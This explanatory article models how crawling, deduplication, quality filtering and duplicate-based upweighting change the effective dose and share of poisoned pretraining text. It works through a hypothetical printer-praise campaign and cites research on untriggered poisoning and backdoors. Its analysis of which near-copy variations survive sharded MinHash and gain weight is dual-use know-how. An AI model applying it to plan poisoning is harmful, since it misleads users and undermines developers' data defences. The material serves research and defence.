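# How deduplication, quality filtering and source upweighting change the effective dose of poisoned pretraining text

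## From published pages to training exposures

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model. The model is trained on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each one from those before it. Most of that text comes from the web. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 15-trillion-token training set, OpenAI and Anthropic run their own scrapers, but many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been collecting web pages since 2007. Common Crawl now adds a dated release, called a crawl snapshot, about once a month. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages.

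Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to add to the training data. For example, a company that wants chatbots to recommend its printers could fill the web with pages praising them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied attacks of this sort in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and call them "belief manipulation". One of their examples is a model that always suggests HP printers over Epson ones. A more general name is untriggered poisoning, which means planting text that shifts a model's ordinary answers for every user, with no secret phrase needed to activate it.

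A backdoor, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger string. An invented trigger string occurs nowhere else in the data, so nothing there contradicts what the planted text teaches about it, whereas praise of a printer has to compete with everything else the model reads about printers. The lack of competing text may be part of the reason that about 250 documents suffice for a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

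Wanting to be in training data is common enough that Common Crawl's *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) offers search marketers a free guide to staying visible in its crawl. That is not poisoning, but the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation, comes much closer. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its data, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. How often any model was trained on those articles depends on what happened to them between publication and training.

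### The pipeline in order

Crawling, the first step, already loses pages. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive is a sample of the web and generally holds a random selection of a site's pages. Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a link-based measure of how near a site lies to the well-connected core of the web. Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel, replying to Hugo (2023) in the mailing-list thread *Mixture of questions*, explained that a domain's rank determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. Twenty thousand pages on a few obscure domains may therefore yield far fewer than twenty thousand captures.

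The captured fraction is also hard to measure. Common Crawl (2026) points out that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, so the latest snapshot alone does not show how much of a site the archive holds. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) propose a way to estimate coverage from successive crawls using only the archive's own data.

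Next, extraction software reduces each page's HTML to its main text, dropping menus, headers and other boilerplate. Common Crawl stores pages as the server sends them, before any scripts run. Most web advertising loads by script, so it is missing from the stored HTML and cannot be extracted. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Our printer company could spend its whole budget on script-loaded advertising and add nothing to the training data.

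The steps after extraction are easiest to follow for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published document counts for most of them in *Olmo 3*. They started with 104 snapshots. Rule-based filters removed pages from blocklisted sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages heavy with symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases. A language identifier then kept only pages with English text.

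The developers then deduplicated the documents in three passes. The first removed exact copies. The second looked for near-duplicates, documents that share most but not all of their wording, using MinHash, a method that estimates the overlap of two documents from short signatures. The developers kept the most recently crawled member of each duplicate cluster, a group of documents that deduplication treats as copies of one another. The third pass cut long passages that recur across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

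Olmo 3's developers then ran a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, on the remaining text. The classifier was trained on chat transcripts and answers to questions as examples of good text, and on ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. The developers divided the web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands.

The last steps set how much of each topic and source to use. To choose these proportions, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula to the results. The resulting mixture greatly increases the share of science and software at the expense of other subjects, so praise of a programming tool would fall in a favoured topic, while praise of a printer might not. Within each topic, the developers also repeated the best-scoring documents. Showing a source or document to the model more often than it naturally occurs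 is called upweighting. In their example curve, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, the maximum they allowed.

| Stage of Olmo 3's web data | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 snapshots | 252.6 |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
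| Contributing to the final training mix | 3.15 |

About one in eighty crawled documents contributed any text to the training mix. The starting count is inflated because it includes repeat captures of the same page across snapshots. Even so, the losses are large enough that the number of pages published is a poor guide to the number a model is trained on.

Other developers arrange the steps differently. FineWeb's pipeline applies rules, deduplicates each snapshot separately, and then applies more rules. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first removed exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. They then ran their rules and classifiers before looking for near-duplicates and pages that say the same thing in other words.

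The order of filtering and deduplication can change whether a text survives. Suppose half the copies in a duplicate cluster would fail a filter. If the filter runs first, the text survives in the copies that pass. If deduplication runs first and keeps one copy at random, as FineWeb's does, the text survives only if that copy passes the filter.

The settings matter at least as much. Li and colleagues loosened the usual rules to keep technical writing, and 87.3% of documents passed, whereas the traditional thresholds would have passed 32.6% of the same collection. A survival rate, the fraction of a given kind of text that remains after a given curation step, therefore depends on both the text and the pipeline.

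### Effective dose

The effective dose is the number of times a model in training reads text carrying the planted claim, after all curation and repetition. It is a product of five numbers:

effective dose = *N* × *c* × *d* × *q* × *w*

*N* is the number of pages published, and *c* is the fraction of them that the crawler captures and the extraction software preserves. Deduplication leaves a fraction *d* of those pages, and a fraction *q* of the remainder passes both the rule-based filters and the classifier. The model trains on each surviving document an average of *w* times. If a campaign publishes 1,000 pages, with *c* = 0.6, *d* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *w* = 2, then 30 documents survive and the model trains on the claim 60 times.

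Each fraction applies to what the earlier steps left, so the product also holds for a pipeline that filters before it deduplicates, though *d* and *q* may then take different values. If several captures of one page survive deduplication, they count towards *w* because the model reads that page more than once. Later stages of training also count towards *w*. After its main run, Olmo 3 had a shorter one on 100 billion tokens, of which 22.4 billion came from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl.

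*w* can be below 1 even for a reputable source. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3.69 billion available, an average of about 0.7 readings, although Wikipedia is the usual example of a source that developers repeat. A collection of mathematical web pages in the same mix averaged about 4.5 readings.

The closest published formula to this one is what Graf and colleagues apply to comments posted on other people's websites. They multiply the chance that a page accepts comments, the chance that a comment survives extraction, and the chance that the result passes curation, to get about 0.13%. Their formula covers only the steps up to the text entering the corpus, so it has no term equivalent to *w*.

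### Dose share

A count of exposures to a planted claim means little without knowing what else the training data contains on the subject. Counter-evidence is training text that contradicts the planted claim or supports a rival claim. The dose share is the effective dose divided by all training exposures on either side of the question. In the simplest case, with *P* exposures to the planted claim and *C* to counter-evidence, the share is *P* / (*P* + *C*).

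A filter that keeps the same fraction *k* of planted text and counter-evidence changes the dose but not the share, because *k* cancels in *kP* / (*kP* + *kC*). For example, a filter that discards nine tenths of all writing about printers cuts the campaign's dose by nine tenths and leaves its share unchanged. Similarly, training on everything twice doubles the dose without changing the share. The share changes only if a step treats the two kinds of text differently. If it keeps a fraction *a* of the planted text and *b* of the counter-evidence, the ratio of planted to opposing exposures changes from *P*/*C* to (*P*/*C*) × (*a*/*b*).

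Dose share is easily confused with the poisoning rate that most training experiments report, which is planted text as a fraction of the whole dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly use a rate of 0.1%, or a billion planted tokens in every trillion. A campaign of 20,000 pages at a thousand tokens each would be about 0.0003% of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. If hardly anyone else has written about the product, the same campaign could still supply nearly all the training text about it.

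Suppose a campaign publishes 20,000 pages praising a product, made up of 400 distinct texts, each in 50 near-identical versions. 300 independent pages and one Wikipedia article favour a rival. Let *c* = 1 for all of them, so that every page reaches the developer as clean text. If the campaign's sites are new and have few links, this overstates how much of its text gets through, for the reasons given above.

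With no curation, the model trains on each page once. The campaign's effective dose is 20,000 out of 20,301 total exposures, so its dose share is 20,000 / 20,301, or 98.5%. That is about 66 exposures to the planted claim for each exposure to the counter-evidence. A share this large is hard to reduce much by filtering alone. A classifier that passed all the counter-evidence and only half the campaign's pages would only lower the share to 10,000 / 10,301, or 97.1%.

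Neither number measures what the model learns. With very few exposures on either side, a model may learn little about the product, whatever the share. The effect also may not rise steadily with the planted fraction. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments (short further training of a finished model) in which the planted behaviour appeared most often at intermediate fractions of poisoned examples and less often at higher ones. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples differs greatly from pretraining, but the result is reason enough not to treat a 98.5% share as a 98.5% chance of success.

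### How researchers can measure the factors

Researchers have mostly studied the factors one at a time. Much about *d* can be calculated without training a model. The settings of a MinHash step are often public, and they determine how likely the step is to match two texts of a given similarity. Developers also train models on the same data deduplicated in different ways. Those experiments show how much weight a duplicated document ends up with and whether the model improves, but the duplicates are ordinary web pages rather than planted text.

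One can estimate *q* by running planted text through a real filter and counting how much passes. The result depends heavily on the text. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of a backdoor attack, reports that an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of its planted texts as low quality. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that deliberately faulty code from a data-poisoning service passed a public curation pipeline about as often as genuine code did. Neither result transfers directly to fluent product praise. Mixture experiments, which vary how often a model reads a chosen source, can inform estimates of *w*.

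Defenders want to know whether poisoned text changes a model's answers, and training runs with planted text come closest to testing this. But the experimenters usually choose the dose themselves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, for example, put their planted documents straight into the training set and leave the effectiveness of filters to future work. Studies of real corpora can show that coordinated text got through an actual pipeline, but they seldom show what it did to a model.

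No published experiment appears to vary deduplication, filtering and repetition together and then train a model on each result. Graf and colleagues come closest. They estimate how much planted text survives one pipeline, Olmo 3's, and then separately train models on fixed amounts of planted text mixed into already curated web data. Estimating how curation changes a model's answers requires multiplying results like these together and assuming that a text's chance of surviving is unrelated to how strongly it affects the model.

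## Calculating how far duplicate removal shrinks mass-produced text

Developers adopted deduplication, which determines *d* in the effective-dose formula, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a web dataset. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output from it word for word. Models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorised text a tenth as often. Deduplication also reduces the volume of near-identical text praising a printer, whether or not anyone suspects a campaign.

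### What each method compares

Exact hashing converts each document's text into a short number and keeps one document per number. Olmo 3's developers used 128-bit numbers, long enough that two different texts almost never share one. The method takes little compute and catches verbatim mirrors and repeat captures of an unchanged page, but changing a single character produces a different number. Exact hashing would therefore remove nothing from the example campaign of 20,000 pages, where every version of a text differs slightly from the others.

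MinHash still matches texts after small edits, even edits that reverse the meaning. A review that recommends a printer and a copy with "not" inserted are near-duplicates, so a pipeline that detects them keeps only one.

Repeated-substring removal works on passages instead of whole documents, so a page with one copied paragraph can lose that paragraph and keep the rest. The usual tool is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it, which places identical passages next to one another. Software then cuts repeated passages above a minimum length. Olmo 3's minimum is 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, while other developers often use 50 tokens.

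Embedding-based deduplication compares documents by meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that documents with similar content get similar vectors. The developer then removes documents whose vectors are very close together. This can catch a paraphrase that shares no phrases with the original. It can also remove independent articles that happen to make the same point, and documents with close vectors may still disagree.

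Methods that compare wording also differ in how many duplicates they find. In tests reported in *LSHBloom* (2024), MinHash and a compressed variant of it had the best balance between missed duplicates and false alarms, except when duplicates made up more than 60% of the data. A paragraph-matching method from the Dolma dataset found fewer than 40% of the duplicates.

### The chance of catching a near-copy

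MinHash pipelines measure the overlap between two documents by their Jaccard similarity, *s*, which is the number of distinct word sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Penedo and colleagues used sequences of five words for FineWeb. The value of *s* ranges from 0 for documents with no five-word sequence in common to 1 for identical documents.

Computing *s* for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each five-word sequence an arbitrary but fixed number, and the software records the smallest number in each document. Each distinct sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents have the same smallest number if they share that sequence and different ones otherwise, so the probability of a match is *s*.

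A single hash function gives only a yes or a no. FineWeb therefore uses 112 of them and divides the resulting minima into 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if all eight minima agree in at least one band. In general, with *b* bands of *r* minima each, the probability that a given band agrees completely is s^r. The probability that it does not is 1 − s^r, and the probability that no band does is (1 − s^r)^b. So:

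chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Adding bands makes matches more likely, while adding minima to each band makes them less likely. Olmo 3 uses 26 bands of 11 minima each, computed on sequences of five tokens rather than five words. RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, used 450 bands of 20.

| Similarity *s* | FineWeb | Olmo 3 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
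| 0.7 | 56% | 41% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | 99% | over 99.9% |

None of these settings has a perfectly sharp threshold. RefinedWeb's comes closest, but it needs 9,000 hash functions per document. Penedo and colleagues judged that using fewer saved enough computation to justify the extra uncertainty.

Working pipelines miss near-copies at about the rate expected from the table. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the signatures of every pair among 3 million Common Crawl pages and counted pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7 as near-duplicates. That comparison took five days, while a standard MinHash pipeline took two hours and found 92% of those pairs.

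Now suppose that each of the campaign's 400 texts is a 500-word store page, and that its 50 versions differ only in the name of a city, which occurs in ten scattered places. A 500-word page contains 496 five-word sequences. Changing one word alters the five sequences that include it, so ten scattered changes alter 50 and leave 446 in common. Two versions together contain 446 + 50 + 50 = 546 distinct sequences, so *s* = 446/546, or about 0.82. At FineWeb's settings, the chance that they match is about 95%. If the ten changed words were in a row instead, they would alter only 14 sequences, and *s* would be about 0.95.

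Far fewer than 5% of the pages escape, even though each pair has a 5% chance of being missed, because each page can match any of 49 others. These chances are not independent, since they all involve the page's own signature, so we calculate the result from the bands instead. A page will almost always match at least one other version if, in at least one band, all eight of its minima come from wording that every version shares. The probability of this is (446/496)^8, or 0.43, for a given band. The probability that it happens in none of the 14 bands is 0.57^14, or about 0.0004, so about 8 of the campaign's 20,000 pages would match nothing.

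Clustering then turns matches into groups. If pages A and B both match page C, FineWeb's software puts all three in one duplicate cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. A cluster can contain pages that are less alike than the threshold because approximate duplication, as the programming blog Made of Bugs points out, is not transitive.

Long chains of this sort can include pages that are not really copies. To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues rechecked the clusters using three-token sequences, comparing every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and applying a stricter MinHash setting to larger ones. Our store pages would still count as duplicates, since their similarity on three-word sequences is about 0.89, above the developers' target threshold of 0.80.

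### How widely the pipeline searches

So far we have assumed that one search for duplicates covers the whole corpus. If matching is also perfect, the campaign's 20,000 pages shrink to 400, one for each distinct text, and *d* is 0.02. Many pipelines instead divide the corpus and search each part separately, so they miss near-copies that are in different parts.

FineWeb's parts are crawl snapshots. Suppose the crawler captures the 50 versions of each text over ten snapshots, five in each. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves one version of every text in every snapshot, or 4,000 pages in all. The difference is also large for ordinary web text. Penedo and colleagues started with about 36 trillion tokens and had 4 trillion left when they deduplicated across all snapshots, but 20 trillion when they deduplicated each one separately. They chose the separate version because models trained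 on it scored better.

Olmo 3 searches widely for exact copies and more narrowly for near-copies. Of the documents that reached deduplication, 24% were exact copies of another document in the same snapshot. Another 43% were exact copies of a document in a different snapshot, so searching each snapshot separately would have missed most of the exact copies.

To remove near-duplicates, the developers split the collection into 32 roughly equal parts, called shards, and ran MinHash on each shard separately. This removed about 24% of the remaining documents. Removing repeated substrings, this time in 56 shards, then cut 14% of the text but few whole documents.

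Ettinger and colleagues do not state how they assigned documents to shards. If they did so at random, *n* near-copies spread over *m* shards would occupy, on average,

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^n)

shards, and each occupied shard would keep one copy. With 50 copies and 32 shards, the result is about 25.5, so the 400 texts would leave roughly 10,200 pages. The later substring pass would not reliably remove the rest, because the unchanged stretches between city names average about 45 words, well below the 500-byte minimum. An assignment that kept similar pages together would leave fewer.

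Deduplicating within random shards is least effective against small groups of copies. With 32 shards, two near-copies have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same one, so both usually survive. Of a text's 5,000 versions, only about 32 survive, because each shard keeps one. Beyond a few dozen versions, publishing more adds very little to the effective dose.

We can now add deduplication to the worked example. The 301 opposing pages all survive, because independent authors share little wording.

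| Search for near-duplicates | Campaign pages left | Opposing pages left | Dose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 301 | 98.5% |
| 32 random shards | 10,200 | 301 | 97.1% |
| Ten separate snapshots | 4,000 | 301 | 93.0% |
| Whole corpus | 400 | 301 | 57.1% |

Sharded deduplication halves the dose but barely changes the share, whereas deduplicating the whole corpus together brings the two sides close to parity. The figure for separate snapshots assumes that each page is captured only once. If every snapshot contained all the pages on both sides, separate deduplication would leave 4,000 campaign pages and 3,010 copies of opposing ones. The dose share would then be 57.1%, the same as for whole-corpus deduplication, because recapture multiplies the opposing pages too.

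*DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes another open training set built from Common Crawl, provides evidence that sharding leaves many near-copies in real datasets. It ran a single MinHash search across each of several finished datasets and counted the documents that the search would remove. The search would have removed 45% of the documents remaining in the paper's own reproduction of RefinedWeb, which had been deduplicated in 16 shards, but 0% of those in the official RefinedWeb, which had apparently been deduplicated in a single search.

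The same test would have removed 85% of the documents in the developers' main dataset, which they had deduplicated in 100 shards. That figure overstates the effect of sharding, because the original deduplication used a different matching rule. In a separate test with the original rule, a single search removed 29% of the tokens from a pool of 114 billion and 46% from a pool of 569 billion, because a document is more likely to have a copy in a larger pool.

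Comparing shards with one another finds duplicates that are split across shards, but it requires more computation. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), an account of a Scandinavian-language dataset, describes searching both within shards and between pairs of shards. With 32 shards, there would be 496 pairs to search.

### Comparing new text with everything collected before

Most pipelines build a dataset once and then freeze it, but new crawl snapshots keep arriving, and a campaign may keep publishing for years. A developer who deduplicates each release only against itself will admit new near-copies every time.

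*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that checks each release for duplicates, both within the release and against all earlier ones. The system reduces each MinHash band to a 64-bit band key and stores the keys of past releases in sorted files on disk. It removes a new document if any of the document's keys is already in those files. With 16 bands, the keys take 128 bytes per document, compared with about 6.5 kilobytes for a conventional in-memory table.

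In a test, a single process indexed one billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the keys. The conventional table hit a 900-gibibyte memory limit before reaching 174 million documents. Zyphra, the AI company where the three work, has used PUFFER on more than 30 billion documents. This is about three times as many as Olmo 3's developers had left after deduplication, so searching the whole corpus is feasible even at that scale.

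Within a release, PUFFER keeps one document from each group with the same band key and removes the others. It does not build clusters from chains of matches, because common boilerplate could link huge numbers of otherwise different pages. At FineWeb's settings, PUFFER's rule would leave about 430 pages of our campaign, compared with about 408 under FineWeb's clustering. If the campaign were spread over ten releases, PUFFER would leave about the same total, while searching each release separately would leave about 4,000.

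Keeping a history also gives a document from an earlier release precedence over a later near-copy, so someone who republishes an old review with its verdict reversed cannot displace the original. Olmo 3's pipeline instead keeps the latest capture, so the altered copy could replace the original if both fell into the same shard. But a history that contains planted text can exclude later genuine pages that resemble it. PUFFER lets developers withdraw a dataset's keys, which they could do if they discovered that a source was poisoned.

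FOLD, the system built by Bore and colleagues, finds near-duplicates by linking documents to their nearest neighbours in a graph and following those links to likely matches for each new document. In a test on 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates that a standard MinHash pipeline found, and processed documents up to eight times as fast. The test was small compared with a single crawl snapshot. Any near-duplicate that FOLD misses stays in the corpus permanently.

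### Repetition that deduplication misses

Even a perfect search of the whole corpus leaves 400 campaign pages, because the campaign wrote 400 distinct texts. Two independently worded texts rarely share many five-word sequences, even if they praise the same printer for the same reasons. At *s* = 0.3, which would be a lot of shared wording, FineWeb's settings match about one pair in a thousand. Bore and colleagues therefore treat semantic equivalence, meaning the same content in other words, as a separate problem. After a thorough search for near-duplicates, a campaign's dose depends on how many distinct texts it wrote and hardly at all on how many pages it published.

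Embedding-based methods could reduce the 400 further, and CuraWeb's pipeline included a search for reworded pages. But choosing a threshold becomes harder as a corpus grows. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated educational subset of FineWeb. They then measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents.

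The typical distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster above about 10 million. A fixed deduplication threshold will therefore catch a growing fraction of ordinary documents as the corpus expands, including independent pages that count as counter-evidence. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the distance departed from the steady rate at a tenth of the size, which suggests that machine-written text is less varied.

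Comparing whole pages can also miss a passage copied word for word into otherwise unique pages, because the passage makes up too little of each page. Suppose two 1,000-word pages share only a 100-word endorsement. They have 96 sequences in common out of 1,896, so *s* is about 0.05, and the chance of a match at FineWeb's settings is less than one in a billion. Repeated-substring removal suits this case better, but it removes only passages above the minimum length. Graf and colleagues found that deduplication did not remove the comments they had injected into web pages. Sharding also weakens substring removal. If Olmo 3's pipeline keeps one occurrence of a passage in each of its 56 shards, an endorsement copied onto thousands of pages could still appear 56 times.

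Much of this repetition survives in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose developers removed documents with a similarity above 0.8. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found more than 700,000 sequences that still occurred at least 1,000 times each. They also took 100 sequences of 100 tokens, each with about 1,000 exact copies, and searched 5% of the dataset for near-copies. Scaling up the counts, they estimated that each sequence had an average of about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits. Many such near-copies are harmless. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow a template in which little changes but the name and a few facts.

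### What near-copies add to memorisation

If a pipeline leaves 25 versions of a store page, the model trains on 25 near-copies rather than 25 exact copies. Whether the versions reinforce one another depends on how much a near-copy counts compared with an exact copy. Shilov and colleagues measured this for memorisation. They generated 100-token passages, added each one and several altered versions of it to a training set, and continued pretraining four small models on that set. They then tested how reliably a model's output probabilities revealed whether a passage had been in the training data, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

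When the altered versions had 10 of their 100 tokens replaced at random, each counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, each counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting one random token after every 20 original ones reduced the value less, to 0.83. The often-quoted figure of 0.8 is therefore the top of a range and does not apply to every lightly edited copy. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College London's summary of the research, gives 60% to 80% for copies with a tenth of their text modified.

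Our store pages differ in only 10 words out of 500, so each surviving version should count for more than 0.65 of an exact copy. For memorisation, the 25 versions that random sharding leaves would then be equivalent to at least 16 exact copies. By changing the city name, the campaign loses little of the repetition it would have got from identical pages.

Paraphrases added much less. Versions reworded by three language models counted for 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34 of an exact copy, and the more four-token sequences a paraphrase shared with the original, the more it counted. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which spoils the meaning, counted for 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that these models memorise mainly wording rather than meaning, but they caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

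The test measures whether training on a passage makes its wording more predictable to the model, not whether the model adopts the passage's claims. A model could complete a memorised store page word for word and still recommend a rival printer when a customer asks for advice. Conversely, 400 differently worded texts might shift the model's recommendation without making any one of them easy to reproduce. The low values for paraphrases therefore do not show that rewording weakens untriggered poisoning.

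There is some evidence that rewording matters less to more capable models. Kazdan and colleagues altered 1,000 texts in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as translating them into Chinese, French or German. They then compared gradients, the directions in which training on each text would adjust a model's parameters. The gradients of a text and its altered version were consistently more alike than those of two unrelated English texts in stronger models, but often not in weaker ones.

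If the same holds for independently written praise, a capable model would respond to the campaign's 400 texts somewhat as it would to repeats of a single text, with each one pushing its parameters in a similar direction. Kazdan and colleagues did not test this. The models in their own training runs were too small to recognise shared meaning, so they used exact repeats instead. They also measured how well the models predicted text in general, not what the models learned to assert.

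## Curation experiments in which duplicates raise a document's weight

So far, deduplication has only reduced the campaign's dose. But some developers treat copying as evidence that a text is worth reading. They remove the extra copies, count them, and train the model several times on the copy that remains. In the effective-dose formula, the copies still lower *d* but also raise *w*. The practice grew out of an experiment on FineWeb that did not turn out as its developers expected.

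### Why removing more duplicates made FineWeb worse

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, assuming this would improve their models. They worked back from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so an old page survived only if no later snapshot held a near-copy of it. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and factual knowledge. The model trained on the fully deduplicated text scored only slightly better than one trained on text with all its duplicates, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb. A model trained on snapshots that had each been deduplicated separately matched the RefinedWeb model.

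To find out why, they took a single snapshot from late 2013 and trained two models. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived the full deduplication. The other used the removed text, which they had first deduplicated against itself, leaving 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the researchers looked at the surviving text, they found that it contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting.

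Deduplicating snapshots together usually removes the old copy of a useful page, because such pages tend to stay online or reappear elsewhere and so have a copy in a later snapshot. A junk page that vanished after one crawl has no later copy, so it stays. If a good article appears in 50 snapshots and a page of keywords in one, deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves 50 copies of the article and one of the junk page, while deduplicating them together leaves one of each. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of members, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address, and all four lowered the scores.

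The experiment did not test heavy repetition, however. Its sample of 350 billion tokens was under 2% of the 20 trillion left after separate deduplication, so even a page with 100 copies would appear fewer than twice on average. The result therefore shows that a model benefits from a better chance of reading widely copied pages, but it provides little evidence about the effect of reading one of them 100 times.

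Deduplication can lower a poisoning campaign's dose while raising its dose share. Suppose the campaign's 400 texts appear in ten snapshots, as before, but the 301 opposing pages are older and appear in 50. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves 4,000 exposures to the planted claim and 15,050 to counter-evidence, a dose share of 21%. Deduplicating the whole corpus cuts the campaign's dose to 400 but raises its share to 57.1%, because it removes the extra copies that the opposing pages had accumulated by being around for longer.

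### Rehydration in FineWeb2

FineWeb leaves its repeats in the published dataset. In a discussion on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, one user asked for a fully deduplicated version so that anyone who wanted the repeats could add them back during training. The next dataset in the series, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), allows this through a procedure called rehydration. It covers more than 1,000 languages but not English.

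FineWeb2 first deduplicates each language across all snapshots, with the same MinHash settings as FineWeb. It keeps one document from each duplicate cluster and records how many documents the cluster contained. It then runs rule-based filters on the kept documents and calculates what fraction the filters reject, both overall and for each cluster size. These rejection rates serve as an easily computed measure of quality. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate get a weight of 10, so each appears ten times in the training data. Documents from cluster sizes with a rejection rate above the overall rate get a weight of 1, and the rest get weights in between.

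If the interpolation is linear, the weight for a cluster size with rejection rate *f* is

w = 1 + 9 × (g − f) / (g − m)

where *g* is the overall rejection rate and *m* is the lowest rate for any size. With an overall rate of 40% and a lowest rate of 20%, for example, a size at 30% would get a weight of 5.5.

For French, the filters rejected unique documents and the most heavily copied 0.1% more often than average, and documents with a moderate number of copies least often, so the rejection rate plotted against cluster size forms a U. Most other languages that the researchers checked had the same shape, though its position shifted with the size of the corpus. Before settling on this method, the researchers had trained separate models on documents from different ranges of cluster size, and the results agreed closely with the rejection rates.

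The experiments tested rehydration by training models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Rehydration generally raised benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference.

Our campaign's clusters of 50 would probably fall in the favoured middle of the U, since they are neither unique nor among the most heavily copied documents on the web. Their exact weight would depend on the language, the corpus and the size of the cluster, but not on the text itself. A store page that passes the filters gets as many readings as an admired essay with the same number of copies.

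### TxT360's fixed weights

TxT360, a dataset built by Liping Tang and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. According to Hugging Face's *TxT360* page, the developers deduplicated 99 snapshots and 14 other sources together, which left about 5 trillion tokens, and their recipe for repeating documents expands this to more than 15 trillion. According to an early version of the project's results page on Hugging Face, a document appears in the training data 3 times if it has 2 to 5 duplicates, 5 times if it has 6 to 100, 8 times if it has 101 to 1,000, and 10 times if it has more.

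A campaign text with 50 versions would therefore appear 5 times in training. Whole-corpus deduplication reduces the 20,000 pages to 400, and the weights raise that to 2,000 exposures. This is a tenth of the number of pages published, but five times the dose that deduplication alone would leave.

The effect on the poisoned text's share of the training data depends on how many copies the opposing pages have. TxT360's duplicate counts include repeat captures of the same page in different crawl snapshots, so an unpoisoned page that stays online also gains weight.

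| Treatment after whole-corpus deduplication | Campaign exposures | Opposing exposures | Dose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of every document | 400 | 301 | 57.1% |
| TxT360 weights, opposing pages unique | 2,000 | 301 | 86.9% |
| TxT360 weights, each opposing page captured ten times | 2,000 | 1,505 | 57.1% |
| Highest FineWeb2 weight for the campaign, opposing pages unique | 4,000 | 301 | 93.0% |

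If the crawler also captured every campaign page ten times, the campaign's clusters would grow to 500. Their weight would rise to 8 and the dose share to 68%, while the opposing pages would still be read 5 times each. Additional copies therefore have less and less effect under these weights, and once a text has more than 1,000 duplicates, further copies add nothing.

The evidence that TxT360's weights improve a model is mixed. The developers trained one model on 1.5 trillion tokens of weighted TxT360 and another on the same amount of FineWeb. The TxT360 model scored 58.5 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, against 36.7 for the FineWeb model, but it scored lower on seven of the ten benchmarks. TxT360 also contains Wikipedia and research papers, which could account for much of its higher TriviaQA score. Replying to hankcs in *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, a member of the TxT360 team described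 a second trial, against DataComp-LM's main dataset. After about 800 billion tokens, a model trained on the DataComp-LM data scored about 36 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, while one trained on TxT360 scored close to chance.

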